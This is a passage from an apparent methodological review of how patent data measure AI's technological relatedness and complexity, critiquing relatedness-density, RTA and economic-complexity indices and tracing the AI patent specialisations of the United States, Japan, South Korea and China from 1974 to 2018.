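Selecting AI patents by a computing code distorts an AI-specific space as well as RTA. Suppose 400 of 1,000 AI patents combine computing with medical technology and the other 600 combine control with transport. A search that requires a computing code finds only the first 400. Computing then appears on every patent in the network and looks like the centre of AI, while the link between control and transport disappears.

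The keyword search used by Leusin and colleagues had no such requirement, so a rule of this kind does not explain why computer technology is central in their AI network. The way researchers select AI patents affects the global space much less, because those patents make up so little of it.

A similar problem affects tests of whether relatedness predicts new patents. A single patent with codes for computing and optics increases the country's count in both fields and makes the two fields look more related. If researchers measure relatedness and patenting in the same period, some of the association between them comes from counting the same patents twice. Measuring relatedness in an earlier period reduces the problem.

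### Does relatedness predict new patents?

The most detailed recent test is a study by D'Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli, which the IZA research network published as a discussion paper in July 2026. It covers 670 technology classes in 302 European regions from 1986 to 2021, divided into nine four-year periods. The sample contains 1,473,330 combinations of region, technology and period, excluding those with missing data.

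D'Alessandro and colleagues examined whether a region produces more patents in technologies close to its existing strengths, and whether local knowledge of AI changes this relationship. They measured AI knowledge as a stock of AI patents. In each period they divided the previous stock by 1.15, because knowledge becomes outdated, and added the region's new AI patents. They left AI patents out of the outcome so that AI would not appear to encourage innovation merely because AI patents were counted as innovation.

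The model predicts the number of patents from relatedness density and the AI stock in the previous period. It controls for whether the region already specialised in the technology, and for population density, income and industrial employment. It also controls for lasting differences between regions and between technologies, and for changes that affected all of them in the same period.

Each extra point of relatedness density was associated with about 2% more patents. A technology one standard deviation (16 points) closer to a region's strengths tended to have about 38% more patents. At an average level of density, doubling a region's stock of AI knowledge was associated with roughly 15% more patents in other technologies.

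The two also interacted. Relatedness mattered less in regions with more AI knowledge, as the coefficients show (0.0240 for density at an average AI stock, and −0.00184 for the interaction). The table applies them to two technologies in the same region whose densities differ by 20 points:

| Region's AI stock | Extra patents per point of density | Extra patents for a 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|
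| None | 3.0% | 80% |
| Average | 2.4% | 62% |
| Highest in the data | 1.5% | 34% |

The advantage of being close to existing strengths falls by about half between the region with the fewest AI patents and the region with the most. Inventors in the region with the most still patent more in familiar areas.

The pattern held when D'Alessandro and colleagues excluded the 10 or 20 technology classes most common among AI patents, so it does not come only from computing and its closest neighbours. It also held when they controlled for research spending, and when they removed patents in information and communication technology (ICT) from the outcome and added a region's ICT stock to the model. When they split the data by period, the effects of AI for 1986 to 2005 were no longer statistically significant once the model excluded ICT patents and included all the controls. The effects for 2006 to 2021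 were larger and remained significant.

D'Alessandro and colleagues suggest that AI helps inventors search unfamiliar areas of technology and find combinations they would otherwise miss. This is plausible, but the researchers counted patents on AI inventions and did not observe anyone using AI in research. A region can use AI heavily without patenting any AI inventions. The researchers also make no claim about causation, and a region whose universities and technology companies are growing might both produce more AI patents and branch out into distant fields without one causing the other.

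*Integrating artificial intelligence into regional technological domains* (Chen and Wu, 2025) examines which technological domains in Chinese regions incorporate AI. AI was more likely to become part of a domain when it was related to technologies within the region, and also when it was related to technologies outside it. Strong relatedness to outside technologies could partly make up for weak relatedness within the region. A check using American data supported these results.

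The two studies are compatible, because a region may find it easier to adopt AI in areas related to what it already knows and then use AI to move into less familiar ones. But Chen and Wu's results show a gap in the usual density measure, which counts only a place's own specialisations. A region with little computing of its own but close ties to a region with a lot may be better prepared for AI than its density would indicate.

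### From regions to countries

These results may not apply to countries, even though the formula is the same. A country's density combines the strengths of places that may have little to do with one another. If one region specialises in medical technology and another, 1,000 kilometres away, in computing, the country will appear well prepared for medical AI. How prepared it actually is depends on whether the doctors and engineers work together. A regional measure would show that neither place has both strengths.

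Countries also differ in ways that regions of the same country do not, such as in patent law and trade policy. Some of these differences can affect both the fields a country specialises in and its AI patents. The 302 regions that D'Alessandro and colleagues studied lie in 34 countries, so many of them share the same national conditions. The regression on relatedness density in the *Methodological Appendix* has only four countries and 36 observations, too few to separate many influences.

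D'Alessandro and colleagues also use a different comparison group, the European total, so a region can count as specialised in computing even if its share of computing patents is low by world standards. Their data include only patent families with an application at the European or American office or through the PCT. In a worldwide comparison, this restriction would leave out many Chinese inventions.

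Chun and colleagues found a strong effect of relatedness density across 204 countries, although many of their patent counts were very small. Petralia and co-authors, whom the preprint cites, found that countries tend to move into related technologies, but that this tendency weakens as they develop. If that also applies to AI, relatedness density should better predict where a country new to the field will begin than what the United States or Japan will do next.

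## Measuring the complexity of technologies and countries

Two fields can be equally close to a country's strengths and still differ greatly in difficulty. Complexity indices are meant to estimate that difficulty from a table with a row for each country, a column for each field, and a 1 wherever the country's RTA is at least 1. Depending on the calculation, the most capable countries get either high or low values. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2021 preprint by Leusin, Jindra and Hain, appears to interpret its values the wrong way round.

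### The method of reflections

Suppose four countries specialise in some or all of four fields:

| | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Country B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Country C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Country D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ubiquity | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

A country's diversity is its row total, and a field's ubiquity is its column total. The pattern is nested, because each country has all the specialisations of the countries below it. Field 4 is probably the hardest, since only one country specialises in it and that country also specialises in every field the others do.

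Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009), in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, introduced the method of reflections to draw such conclusions from trade data. It starts with diversity and ubiquity, then repeatedly replaces each value with an average taken from the other side of the table:

Country's value after N steps = sum of its fields' values after N − 1 steps ÷ its diversity

Field's value after N steps = sum of its countries' values after N − 1 steps ÷ its ubiquity

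A country's fields are those in which it specialises, and a field's countries are those that specialise in it. After one step, a country's value is the average ubiquity of its fields. For country A, this is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4, or 2.5.

| Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (diversity) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 (average ubiquity of the country's fields) | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
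| 3 | 2.88 | 3 | 3.13 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 3.06 | 3 | 2.94 | 2.88 |

The order of countries reverses with each step, so the most capable country has the lowest value after one step and the highest after two. For countries, even-numbered steps give extended measures of diversity, so a high value suggests complexity. Odd-numbered steps give extended measures of ubiquity, so a high value suggests that the country does what many others can do.

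For fields, unlike countries, a high value suggests complexity only after an odd number of steps. In this symmetrical example, fields 1 to 4 have the same values as countries A to D, so after two steps the highest value (3.25) belongs to field 1, the most common field, while field 4 has 2.5.

Hidalgo and Hausmann apply this reasoning to Malaysia and Pakistan, which each had 104 significant export products. On average, 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's. The countries exporting Malaysia's products were also more diversified, with an average of 163 significant export products, compared with 142 for those exporting Pakistan's. Both differences suggest that Malaysia had the more complex economy.

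Further steps add information from more distant parts of the table. Pakistan, Chile and Singapore exported similar numbers of products in 2000 despite large differences in income, and the later steps rank them in order of income. With more steps, countries' values also became more correlated with income and less correlated with population.

### The standard index

In the nested example, the gap between A and D halves at every step, so after many steps all four values are close to 3. Researchers now usually calculate the pattern behind these shrinking differences directly. Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym (2017), in *Interpreting Economic Complexity*, give the formula:

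M̃ = D⁻¹ M U⁻¹ Mᵀ

M is the table of specialisations, D is a matrix with the countries' diversities on its diagonal, and U is a matrix with the fields' ubiquities on its diagonal. The result has a row and a column for each country and measures how similar the countries' specialisations are. A shared field counts for more when few countries specialise in it. For example, countries A and B share fields 1, 2 and 3, which contribute 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2, or 1.08, before the division by diversity.

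An eigenvector is a set of scores that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix. The eigenvalue is the factor by which the scores grow or shrink. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is always 1, and its eigenvector gives every country the same score. The economic complexity index (ECI) is the eigenvector for the second-largest eigenvalue. In the nested example, that eigenvalue is 1/4, and the scores of A, B, C and D are 1, 0, −1 and −2. Researchers usually subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

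Swapping countries and fields in the calculation gives an index for fields, often called the product complexity index. Apart from scaling, a country's score is the average score of the fields it specialises in, and a field's score is the average score of the countries specialised in it.

The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale represents high complexity. If 1, 0, −1 and −2 form an eigenvector, so do −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a computer may return either. Researchers have to choose the sign, usually so that more diverse countries tend to have higher scores. If they don't check it, the published ranking may be reversed.

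### The direction of the preprint's results

Leusin, Jindra and Hain used the method of reflections with one step for countries and two for AI's fields. Both choices produce an average ubiquity, as Balland confirms in *Package {EconGeo}*, the manual for the software they used. In their preprint, they also describe the values as average ubiquity, but they interpret a rise as an "increase in complexity". By that reading, country D would be the most complex country in the nested example and field 1 the most complex field.

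By default, the software uses 20 steps for countries and 19 for fields. A high value means high complexity when the number of steps is even for countries and odd for fields. The preprint uses one step for countries and two for fields, so on both of its scales a high value means low complexity.

The software's source code for fields, *R/mort.r*, never reverses the order of the scores. After two steps, it returns the plain averages. Beyond two steps, it rescales them from 0 to 100, and the manual describes 100 as the maximum complexity. With four steps, it would give 100 to field 1, the field in which every country specialises. The manual's description is therefore correct for fields only when the number of steps is odd.

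The preprint describes no step that reverses the values, so its rankings of countries probably need to be reversed. It ranks Japan as the least complex of the four countries in the first interval (1974 to 1988) and the United States as the most complex in the third (2004 to 2018). On the usual reading, the same values would make Japan the most complex in the first interval and the United States the least complex in the third.

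For Japan, the reversed result is more plausible. The preprint found it specialised in all four of AI's core fields in the first interval, so last place in complexity is surprising. According to the *Methodological Appendix* to the 2025 article, Japan also had the highest diversity of the four countries from 1974 to 1978, with 20 general specialisations out of a possible 35. The United States had 16, South Korea 13 and China 11. Hidalgo and Hausmann would expect a complex economy to combine high diversity with unusual specialisations.

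But reversing the order does not prove that the United States was the least complex in the third interval. A one-step measure is crude because it ignores a country's diversity and what else the other countries that specialise in its fields can do. A country whose only specialisation is a rare field would rank very high on it. The sensible correction is to recalculate the ranking with the standard index and check the index's sign.

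The trends over time are also doubtful. The preprint reports that complexity rose in all four countries, except in China in the second interval, and concludes that developing AI probably increased it. Under the usual interpretation, the same rise would mean that complexity fell. Average ubiquity can also rise because more countries appear in the data. If the nested example contained two copies of every country, each field's ubiquity would double, and the one-step values would rise from 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 to 5, 6, 7 and 8, even though no country had gained or lost any ability. Standardising the scores within each interval removes this effect, but then all countries' scores cannot rise together.

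The same problem affects the finding that AI itself became more complex. The preprint sums the two-step values of the fields in each group instead of averaging them, so a group's total can also change when the number of fields with data changes. The results are therefore not good evidence that AI became either more or less complex.

### Centrality labelled as complexity

The preprint's second measure, a field's "degree of complexity", corresponds to the field's centrality score in the technology space and does not use countries. The *Methodological Appendix* calls this score eigenvector centrality in one place and degree in another.

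The preprint scores basic materials chemistry at 0.938 and pharmaceuticals at 0.825, but the analysis of biological materials at only 0.510. Nanotechnology probably ranks last because it is a small field that inventors combine with few others, not because it is simple.

This changes the meaning of several statements in the preprint. It describes AI as moving from the less complex field of basic communication processes (0.376) to the more complex analysis of biological materials, but by these scores AI moved to a better-connected field. Likewise, the field it calls the most complex, computer technology, is the most connected.

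Neither problem affects the main results of the 2025 article. Its code appendix does not calculate a complexity index and uses centrality only to describe the technology spaces.

### The fitness algorithm

In 2012 Tacchella and co-authors proposed a different way to score countries and products. Applied to fields, it has two rules:

Country's fitness = sum of the complexity of its fields

Field's complexity = 1 ÷ sum of (1 ÷ fitness) over the countries specialised in it

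Every score starts at 1, and the calculation divides the scores by their average after each round. The first rule sums scores, whereas the ECI averages them, so a country gains from every additional specialisation. The second rule gives most weight to the weakest countries in a field. If a country with very low fitness can specialise in a field, that field is probably not very difficult, even if many strong countries also specialise in it.

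A fifth country, E, shows how much the choice of index can matter. It specialises only in field 4, which raises that field's ubiquity to 2:

| | Diversity | Average ubiquity of fields | ECI (not standardised) | Fitness after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 | 2.75 | 0.10 | 1.98 |
| Country B | 3 | 3.00 | −0.20 | 1.35 |
| Country C | 2 | 3.50 | −0.25 | 0.73 |
| Country D | 1 | 4.00 | −0.29 | 0.31 |
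| Country E | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Fitness ranks A first and E fourth. The ECI puts E far ahead of A, although A has all of E's specialisations and three more. Reversing the sign of the ECI would put D first and A only fourth. Real tables have many more countries and fields, so one unusual country will rarely dominate them like this, but the example shows that the ECI does not always rank a country higher for being able to do more.

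Fitness tends to favour countries with many specialisations, while the ECI tends to favour those with a few rare ones. If South Korea had eight specialisations in rare electronics fields and China had 18 in more common fields, South Korea could lead on the ECI and China on fitness.

Fitness is also more vulnerable to false specialisations. Armenia's fitness would be very low, so its single patent in electrical machinery could sharply reduce the estimated complexity of that field and the fitness of every country specialised in it. A minimum number of patents is therefore even more important when calculating fitness than for RTA alone.

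### Complexity measured across cities

In 2017 Balland and Rigby published an index of knowledge complexity for American cities, adapting the method of reflections to a table of cities and technologies. They assumed that complex knowledge is found in few places and tends to cluster with other complex knowledge. Using cities has an advantage for a large country, because if computing expertise is concentrated in a few American cities, a table of countries shows only that the United States is specialised in it.

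The scores depend, however, on which places researchers compare. Suppose ten members of the European Union and five other countries specialise in machine tools, giving the field a ubiquity of 15. If researchers treat the EU as one economy and it still has an RTA of at least 1, the ubiquity falls to six. Machine tools will then look more complex, and countries specialised in them will move up the ranking. A field in which only Japan, South Korea and the United States specialise will keep a ubiquity of three.

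Applying city-based scores to other countries also assumes that technologies rare among American cities are rare elsewhere. A technology can be common in East Asia but rare among American cities because American companies have left the industry. A country that specialised in it would still receive a high score.

Balland's software also includes a simpler measure, for which it cites the same article. It divides the logarithm of a field's number of patents by the field's ubiquity. This adjusts for field size, since a field with few patents may have few specialised places just because it is small. With natural logarithms, a field with 10,000 patents and ten specialised places scores 0.92, while one with 100 patents and ten specialised places scores 0.46.

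### Structural diversity

Broekel (2019), in *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies*, avoids the problem of location by measuring structural diversity, the variety of patterns in the network formed by a technology's parts. A table, for example, has four legs that each connect only to the top, so its network is a star, which takes very little information to describe. The networks of other technologies combine stars, triangles, hierarchies and other patterns, and take more information to describe.

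Broekel used 3,137,881 applications to the European Patent Office from 1980 to 2015 and divided them into 655 technologies. For each technology, the most detailed classification codes on its patents served as components, with a link between any two that appeared on the same patent. The calculation took up to 50 random samples from each network and scored each sample as follows:

Network score = (modules per component × ratio of three-part to four-part patterns) ÷ (variation in module size × variation in the network's eigenvalues)

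A module is a group of closely connected components. Broekel averaged the scores over the samples, took the logarithm and reversed the sign, so that high values indicate complex technologies. A completely random network would score highest, but real technologies are unlikely to have such a network.

In Broekel's results, complexity increased over time, as commonly expected, and technologies with high scores involved more research spending and collaboration. But complex technologies appeared geographically concentrated only after Broekel allowed for their size. Indices based on ubiquity can therefore underrate large technologies, which can be both complex and widespread.

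Using structural diversity instead of the ECI to measure complexity would change national rankings most where a difficult technology has spread. Suppose ten countries come to specialise in computer technology over 20 years while the technology grows more intricate. Its ubiquity rises, which tends to lower its score on the ECI, but its structural diversity rises too. A country that had specialised in computing throughout could therefore fall on the ECI but rise on an index based on structural diversity.

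The measure ignores how often inventors combine two components, so a link that appears on one patent counts as much as one that appears on thousands. Its components are classification codes, so a field may look more complex only because patent offices have divided it more finely. The measure also scores only technologies. To rank countries, researchers would still have to decide whether to add or average the scores of each country's technologies, which is the main difference between fitness and the ECI.

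An older measure, from Fleming and Sorenson (2001), assumes that inventors rarely combine components that are hard to combine. Broekel points out that inventors may also avoid a combination because nobody would buy the result.

### Capabilities or similarity

Mealy and colleagues proved that the ECI is equivalent to a standard method for dividing a network into two groups. The method splits the network so that members of each group are similar to each other and different from the other group, and the groups are not too unequal in size. Countries with positive scores fall in one group and countries with negative scores in the other. On this view, the index places countries with similar specialisations close together on a line, and does not measure how many capabilities each country has.

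Country E fits this interpretation well. B, C and D have similar specialisations and similar scores, and E is at the other end of the scale because it shares no fields with them. A scores between E and that group because it shares fields with both.

Mealy and colleagues also stress that the ECI is mathematically orthogonal to diversity, which means that multiplying each country's diversity by its score and adding the results always gives zero. In the original nested example, 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−2) = 0. But the scores in that example rank the countries in the same order as diversity, and the ordinary correlation between the two is 1. The ECI and diversity can therefore be closely related in a particular dataset even though they are orthogonal in this sense.

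The index can still be useful when interpreted as a measure of similarity. In trade data, it orders countries roughly from poor to rich. Mealy and colleagues also calculated it from employment in British local authorities and American states, where it was strongly correlated with earnings or output per person, while diversity was not informative.

In patent data, the main difference between countries may be whether they specialise in electronics or in chemicals and machinery, rather than how difficult their technologies are. The index would then place Japan and South Korea towards one end because of their electronics industries, and electronics would look simple or complex depending on which sign the researchers chose. Listing the fields at both ends of the scale is a quick way to check for this.

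In one of two replies to the criticism, *Reinterpreting Economic Complexity* (Bottai and Di Iorio, 2024) shows that the indices group countries and products at the same time, matching each group of countries with the products it tends to export. This restores the link between countries and products in the original method, but the result is still a grouping by similarity.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025) make a more direct defence in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*. In their model, each country has a certain probability of possessing each capability, and each activity has a certain probability of requiring it. A simplified version shows why this separates countries. If one country succeeds at each step of production 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, their chances of completing a two-step product are 81% and 36%. For a ten-step product, the chances are 35% and 0.6%. The more capable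 country's relative advantage therefore grows with the number of steps.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski prove that, in a model with one capability, the ECI separates countries with above-average capability from those below average. In simulations with many capabilities, the index rose with a country's average capability, even when more than half of the capabilities were assigned at random. Countries with similar levels of capability specialise in similar things, so grouping countries by similarity can give the same result as ranking them by capability.

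The model also contradicts Hidalgo and Hausmann's original description of the measures as generalised diversity. In the model, diversity rises with capability only up to a point, after which the most capable countries concentrate on complex activities. This would explain why small, specialised economies such as Switzerland and Singapore have high scores. It is also an argument against fitness, which gives higher scores to countries with a broader range of activities.

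These results depend on the model, though. Hidalgo and Stojkoski show that the ECI can recover countries' capabilities if those capabilities determine what the countries specialise in, but that it fails for some other kinds of production. Patents may not meet the conditions, since subsidies, patent law and company strategy also affect where applicants file.

### Rare and difficult fields

Besides a lack of demand, Broekel lists reasons why a field can be rare without being difficult, including its age, popularity and place of origin, natural conditions, and distance. For example, engineers in landlocked countries are unlikely to patent deep-sea fishing equipment, however capable they are.

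The RTA formula can also make a field look rare. Suppose one country files half of the world's patents and 10% of its patents are in optics, compared with 4% in every other country. The world average is 7%, so only the large country is specialised and the ubiquity of optics is 1. If the large country's share falls to 4%, every country has an RTA of exactly 1 and counts as specialised under the usual rule. Optics goes from the lowest possible ubiquity to the highest, although only one country has changed what it patents. Because China files so many of the world's patents, its choices could greatly affect which fields appear complex.

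The usual reply is that complexity indices also reflect what else a field's specialists can do. Hidalgo and Hausmann supported this by using American data to count the different occupations needed to make each product. They found that more diversified countries exported products requiring more occupations. They also compared the real trade network with four kinds of randomised network, and found that differences in diversity and ubiquity alone could not explain why diversified countries export less common products.

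The evidence from AI patents is weaker. Chun and colleagues found that countries were slightly more likely to enter complex AI subclasses than simple ones, the opposite of what one would expect if complexity measured only difficulty. Countries may try harder to enter complex fields because those fields are more valuable, or the index may reflect popularity as well as difficulty.

*Measuring Technological Complexity Using Japanese Patents* (2025) applies the same kind of index to companies, and argues that company-level data are useful for finding sophisticated technologies. It leaves a comparison with other indicators, such as patent citations, to future research, and suggests weighting the links by citations, which might reduce the influence of unimportant patents. Until researchers make such comparisons, the company scores show which technologies have unusual patterns of specialisation,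 but not that those technologies are harder to develop.

### The limits of 35 fields

Even if a complexity index measured difficulty perfectly, using only 35 fields would give frontier AI models the same score as ordinary office software, because both fall under computer technology.

*An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* notes that such broad fields may hide important developments. Petralia and co-authors used 129 patent classes and found clear technological paths, whereas the preprint found that countries' specialisations changed considerably from one interval to the next. The preprint suggests that the difference in detail may explain the different results.

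Finer categories create a different problem, because many countries have few or no patents in each. *Measuring Technological Complexity Using Japanese Patents* warns that the method of reflections can be inaccurate when data are sparse. With subclasses as fine as those in Chun and colleagues' study, a single application can change both a country's diversity and a subclass's ubiquity.

One compromise is to estimate the complexity of detailed classes from all patents and average those scores over the classes that appear on each country's AI patents. The scores would then no longer depend on a few AI patents from small countries. The method would distinguish AI for drug discovery from AI for payroll, because the patents would carry different codes, but not an advanced language model from a simple neural network when examiners put both in the same class.

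## Comparing countries over time: the United States, Japan, South Korea and China, 1974 to 2018

To compare countries over time, researchers must decide how many years each interval covers and whether to recalculate the technology space for each one. They must also account for changes in the world average as other countries file more patents. These choices, and shifts in the world average, can make a country appear to gain or lose a specialisation even when its own patenting has not changed.

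### The length of the intervals

Leusin and colleagues divide the years from 1974 to 2018 into three 15-year intervals. The boundary at 1989 separates the early adopters from the latecomers. Japan and the United States had AI patents from 1975, while South Korea and China had none until 1989. The intervals also roughly match three phases of AI. Expert systems, which apply rules written by people, flourished in the 1980s. Machine learning developed quickly in the 1990s, and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, grew rapidly after 2006.

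Long intervals are necessary because early AI patents are scarce. The United States had 107 in the first interval, or about seven a year across 35 fields, so annual figures would be mostly noise. Even 15 years is too short for some fields. The *Methodological Appendix*, which divides each patent equally among its fields, counts 279 AI patents worldwide in computer technology from 1974 to 1988 but only 1.75 in electrical machinery. Japan's break-in specialisation in electrical machinery in that interval therefore rests on a count of fewer than two patents.

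The last interval has plenty of patents, but more than half of all the AI patents in the data date from its final four years, so its RTAs mostly reflect 2015 to 2018. In *The “Gold Rush” in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026) looked for structural breaks, or abrupt changes in trend, in patents from 1980 to 2019. Most of the breaks came after 2010, and patents on robots with AI functions accelerated sharply from the early 2010s. A boundary around 2010 would therefore fit the technology better than one at 2004, although the intervals would then be unequal.

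Shorter intervals show such changes, but the counts in each are smaller. The appendix uses five-year intervals for its regressions and repeats its permutation test with intervals of 15, 10, 5 and 1 years.

### A fixed space and a moving average

Leusin and colleagues keep the global technology space fixed, so a country's position in it changes only when its specialisations change. The specialisations themselves have no such anchor, because RTA compares each country with an average that depends on everyone else. In this invented example, country A and the other established countries file exactly the same AI patents in both periods, but a large newcomer appears in the second:

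| | AI patents, period 1 | Share in measurement | RTA | AI patents, period 2 | Share in measurement | RTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 12% | 1.14 | 100 | 12% | 0.91 |
| Other established countries | 300 | 10% | 0.95 | 300 | 10% | 0.76 |
| Newcomer | 0 | – | – | 600 | 15% | 1.14 |
| World | 400 | 10.5% | 1.00 | 1,000 | 13.2% | 1.00 |

Country A loses its specialisation in measurement although its own patents have not changed. If only 5% of the newcomer's AI patents were in measurement, the field's share of AI patents worldwide would fall to 7.2% and A's RTA would rise to 1.67.

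China is the obvious newcomer in the real data. Fang and colleagues report that the United States led in the early years but China later overtook it in the annual number of AI patents. Printing each country's own share of patents in a field next to its RTA would show readers whether the country's share changed or the average did.

### AI's stable core

AI's stable core is the four fields in which it was specialised in all three intervals: computer technology, control, measurement and IT methods for management. It was specialised in basic communication processes only in the first interval, in digital communication in the first and third, and in the analysis of biological materials in the second and third.

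Leusin and colleagues expected the four countries, whose inventors account for more than 92% of AI priority filings, to follow these changes, but the countries often did not. When South Korea and China began to patent AI in the second interval, both specialised within AI in basic communication processes, a field in which AI as a whole had just stopped specialising.

The countries also started from very different places. The appendix gives their general RTAs in six electrical engineering fields from 1974 to 1988:

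| Field | Japan | South Korea | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical machinery | 1.13 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Audio-visual technology | 1.34 | 1.58 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Telecommunications | 1.23 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Digital communication | 1.24 | 1.30 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Basic communication processes | 1.19 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Computer technology | 1.37 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

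### The path of each country

Japan started with some kind of specialisation in every field in which AI was concentrated. In the third interval, according to Leusin and colleagues, it lost its specialisation in computer technology, both in general and within AI, along with specialisations in several neighbouring fields. Either Japan's own mix of patents changed or other countries moved further into computing. China's growth can't explain the loss in computer technology, because China was never specialised in that field, either in general or within AI, so its patents lowered the average and made it easier for Japan to stay above it.

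The United States was below average in all six fields in the table. Its RTA of 0.60 in computer technology means that computing made up a smaller share of American patents than of patents worldwide. It does not measure the size of the American computer industry. The country's early specialisations on the AI side of the network were mostly break-throughs. Leusin and colleagues write that the country did not lose its general specialisation in computer technology over time, but with an RTA of 0.60 it had none in the first interval, so it must have gained the specialisation later and then kept it.

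South Korea began with strengths in audio-visual technology and communications, and it narrowly missed a general specialisation in computer technology. It gained that specialisation in the second interval, when it also began to patent AI. The specialisations it gained later were close to AI's main fields. South Korea fits the theory of relatedness best of the four countries, because it moved from consumer electronics and telecommunications into computing and then into AI.

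China took a different route, through fields mostly related to chemistry. In the third interval it was the only one of the four countries with a break-in specialisation in measurement, the field that links AI with chemistry. Leusin and colleagues use China to question Buarque and co-authors' suggestion that computing may be necessary for developing AI. But AI patents are so concentrated in computing that a country can have thousands of them in the field and still be below the AI average, which weakens this argument.

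China's starting point is also uncertain. Leusin and colleagues say it had no general capabilities in measurement when it began to explore AI, but the appendix lists a general RTA of 1.23 in measurement for 1974 to 1988. Both can be right only if China lost that specialisation in the second interval. China's early counts are also small, with 931 patents in electrical machinery in the first interval, fewer than Bulgaria's 992. China had no modern patent law until 1985, so its figures for the 1970s cover only the few inventors in China whose patents were filed elsewhere.

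### Japan and computer technology after 2004

The preprint *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* contains two conflicting statements about Japan. In the results, Leusin, Jindra and Hain write that only Japan and the United States were specialised in computer technology from 2004 to 2018. In the discussion, they write that Japan was not specialised in any of AI's core fields during the same period.

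The published tables settle only part of this. The appendix prints Japan's general RTA in computer technology for the first interval (1.37) but not for the third. For two other core fields it prints all three intervals:

| Japan | 1974–1988 | 1989–2003 | 2004–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, general | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Control, within AI | 1.10 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| Measurement, general | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
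| Measurement, within AI | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Japan did lose its general specialisations in control and measurement. But its RTA of 1.12 for control within AI contradicts the second statement, unless that statement refers only to general specialisations.

The best evidence on computer technology itself is the later draft, in which Leusin and colleagues report that Japan lost both kinds of specialisation. They also looked at ten narrower subclasses and found that Japan was still strong in parts of computing. Within AI, it led the four countries in image processing, and it had general specialisations in image processing and speech analysis. The conflict may have arisen because Japan could be below average in computer technology as a whole while remaining ahead in some branches.

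### How the share of break-ins rose

To measure how far AI has entered a country's existing strengths, Leusin and colleagues divide its break-in specialisations by all its general specialisations:

Share of break-ins = break-ins ÷ (break-ins + fields with a general specialisation only)

From 1974 to 1988, Japan had ten break-ins and seven fields with only a general specialisation, so its share was 10 ÷ 17, or 59%. China had 16 general specialisations and South Korea had 14, but neither had any AI patents, so their shares were zero. Leusin and colleagues report that the share then rose steadily as AI entered more of the countries' established fields.

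The regressions in the appendix make it possible to estimate the average for the four countries in each five-year interval. The shares for 1974 to 1978 were 5% in Japan, 6.25% in the United States and zero in the other two, an average of 2.8%. Adding the estimated difference between that interval and each later one gives these approximate averages:

| Interval | Average share of break-ins |
|---|---|
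| 1974–1978 | 3% |
| 1979–1983 | 3% |
| 1984–1988 | 19% |
| 1989–1993 | 38% |
| 1994–1998 | 43% |
| 1999–2003 | 48% |
| 2004–2008 | 56% |
| 2009–2013 | 56% |
| 2014–2018 | 69% |

Some of this large rise comes from how the measure works. Countries with no AI patents automatically score zero, and the average doubles between 1984–1988 and 1989–1993, exactly when South Korea and China file their first AI patents. Japan and the United States alone averaged about 38% in 1984–1988, the same as all four countries in 1989–1993, so the average among countries with any AI patents did not rise between those intervals.

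The number of AI patents also matters. A country with three AI patents can be specialised within AI in only a few fields, however broad its strengths are. As it files more, its AI patents reach more fields, including some in which it already has a general specialisation. This is also why the length of the interval matters so much. Japan's share was 59% over the first 15 years, but only 5% and 11% in the first two five-year intervals of that period.

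The results for the ten subclasses call for similar caution. Japan and South Korea both reach a share of 100% in the third interval, but Japan has only two general specialisations among the ten subclasses and South Korea has one. Across all subclasses, the shares rise in the same way as those for the 35 fields, but in the third interval they are about a third as large.

### Which specialisations lasted

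The ten subclasses also show what happened to specialisations within AI that had no general specialisation behind them. Leusin and colleagues found few of these, and most disappeared:

| Country | Lost | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| China | Medical technology, speech analysis | – |
| United States | Control, data recognition, digital communication | – |
| South Korea | Data recognition | Speech analysis |

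South Korea's specialisation in speech analysis is the only exception. The pattern fits the idea that AI skills last longer when a country has a wider base of related industry, but it comes from only seven cases. There are also only three intervals, so a specialisation that first appears in the second interval can last into only one more.

Some of the other findings at this level are harder to interpret because the average changes over time. Leusin and colleagues report that all four countries moved towards a specialisation within AI in "computer systems", the subclass that contains neural networks and other computing models. The RTAs of all countries, weighted by their numbers of AI patents, always average exactly 1, and these four countries file almost all the AI patents. Their RTAs can therefore rise together only if the weights change, for example because a country with a low RTA files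 a growing share of the total. China was below average in this subclass and growing quickly, so its growth would have raised all four RTAs even if no country devoted a larger share of its AI work to the subclass.

### The permutation test

A specialisation can also appear or disappear by chance, and the permutation test in the appendix estimates how often this happens. The test replaces each country's AI patents with the same number of patents (307 for Japan in the first interval) drawn at random from all of that country's patents, leaves the rest of the world's AI patents unchanged, and repeats this 1,000 times.

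A random draw will tend to reproduce the country's general strengths. Suppose a field makes up 8% of AI patents worldwide, and a country draws 100 patents. It will appear specialised within AI if at least eight of them belong to the field. The chance of this depends on how strong the country is in the field generally:

| Field's share of the country's patents | General RTA | Draws of 100 that show a specialisation within AI |
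|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.5 | 92% |
| 6.4% | 0.8 | 31% |

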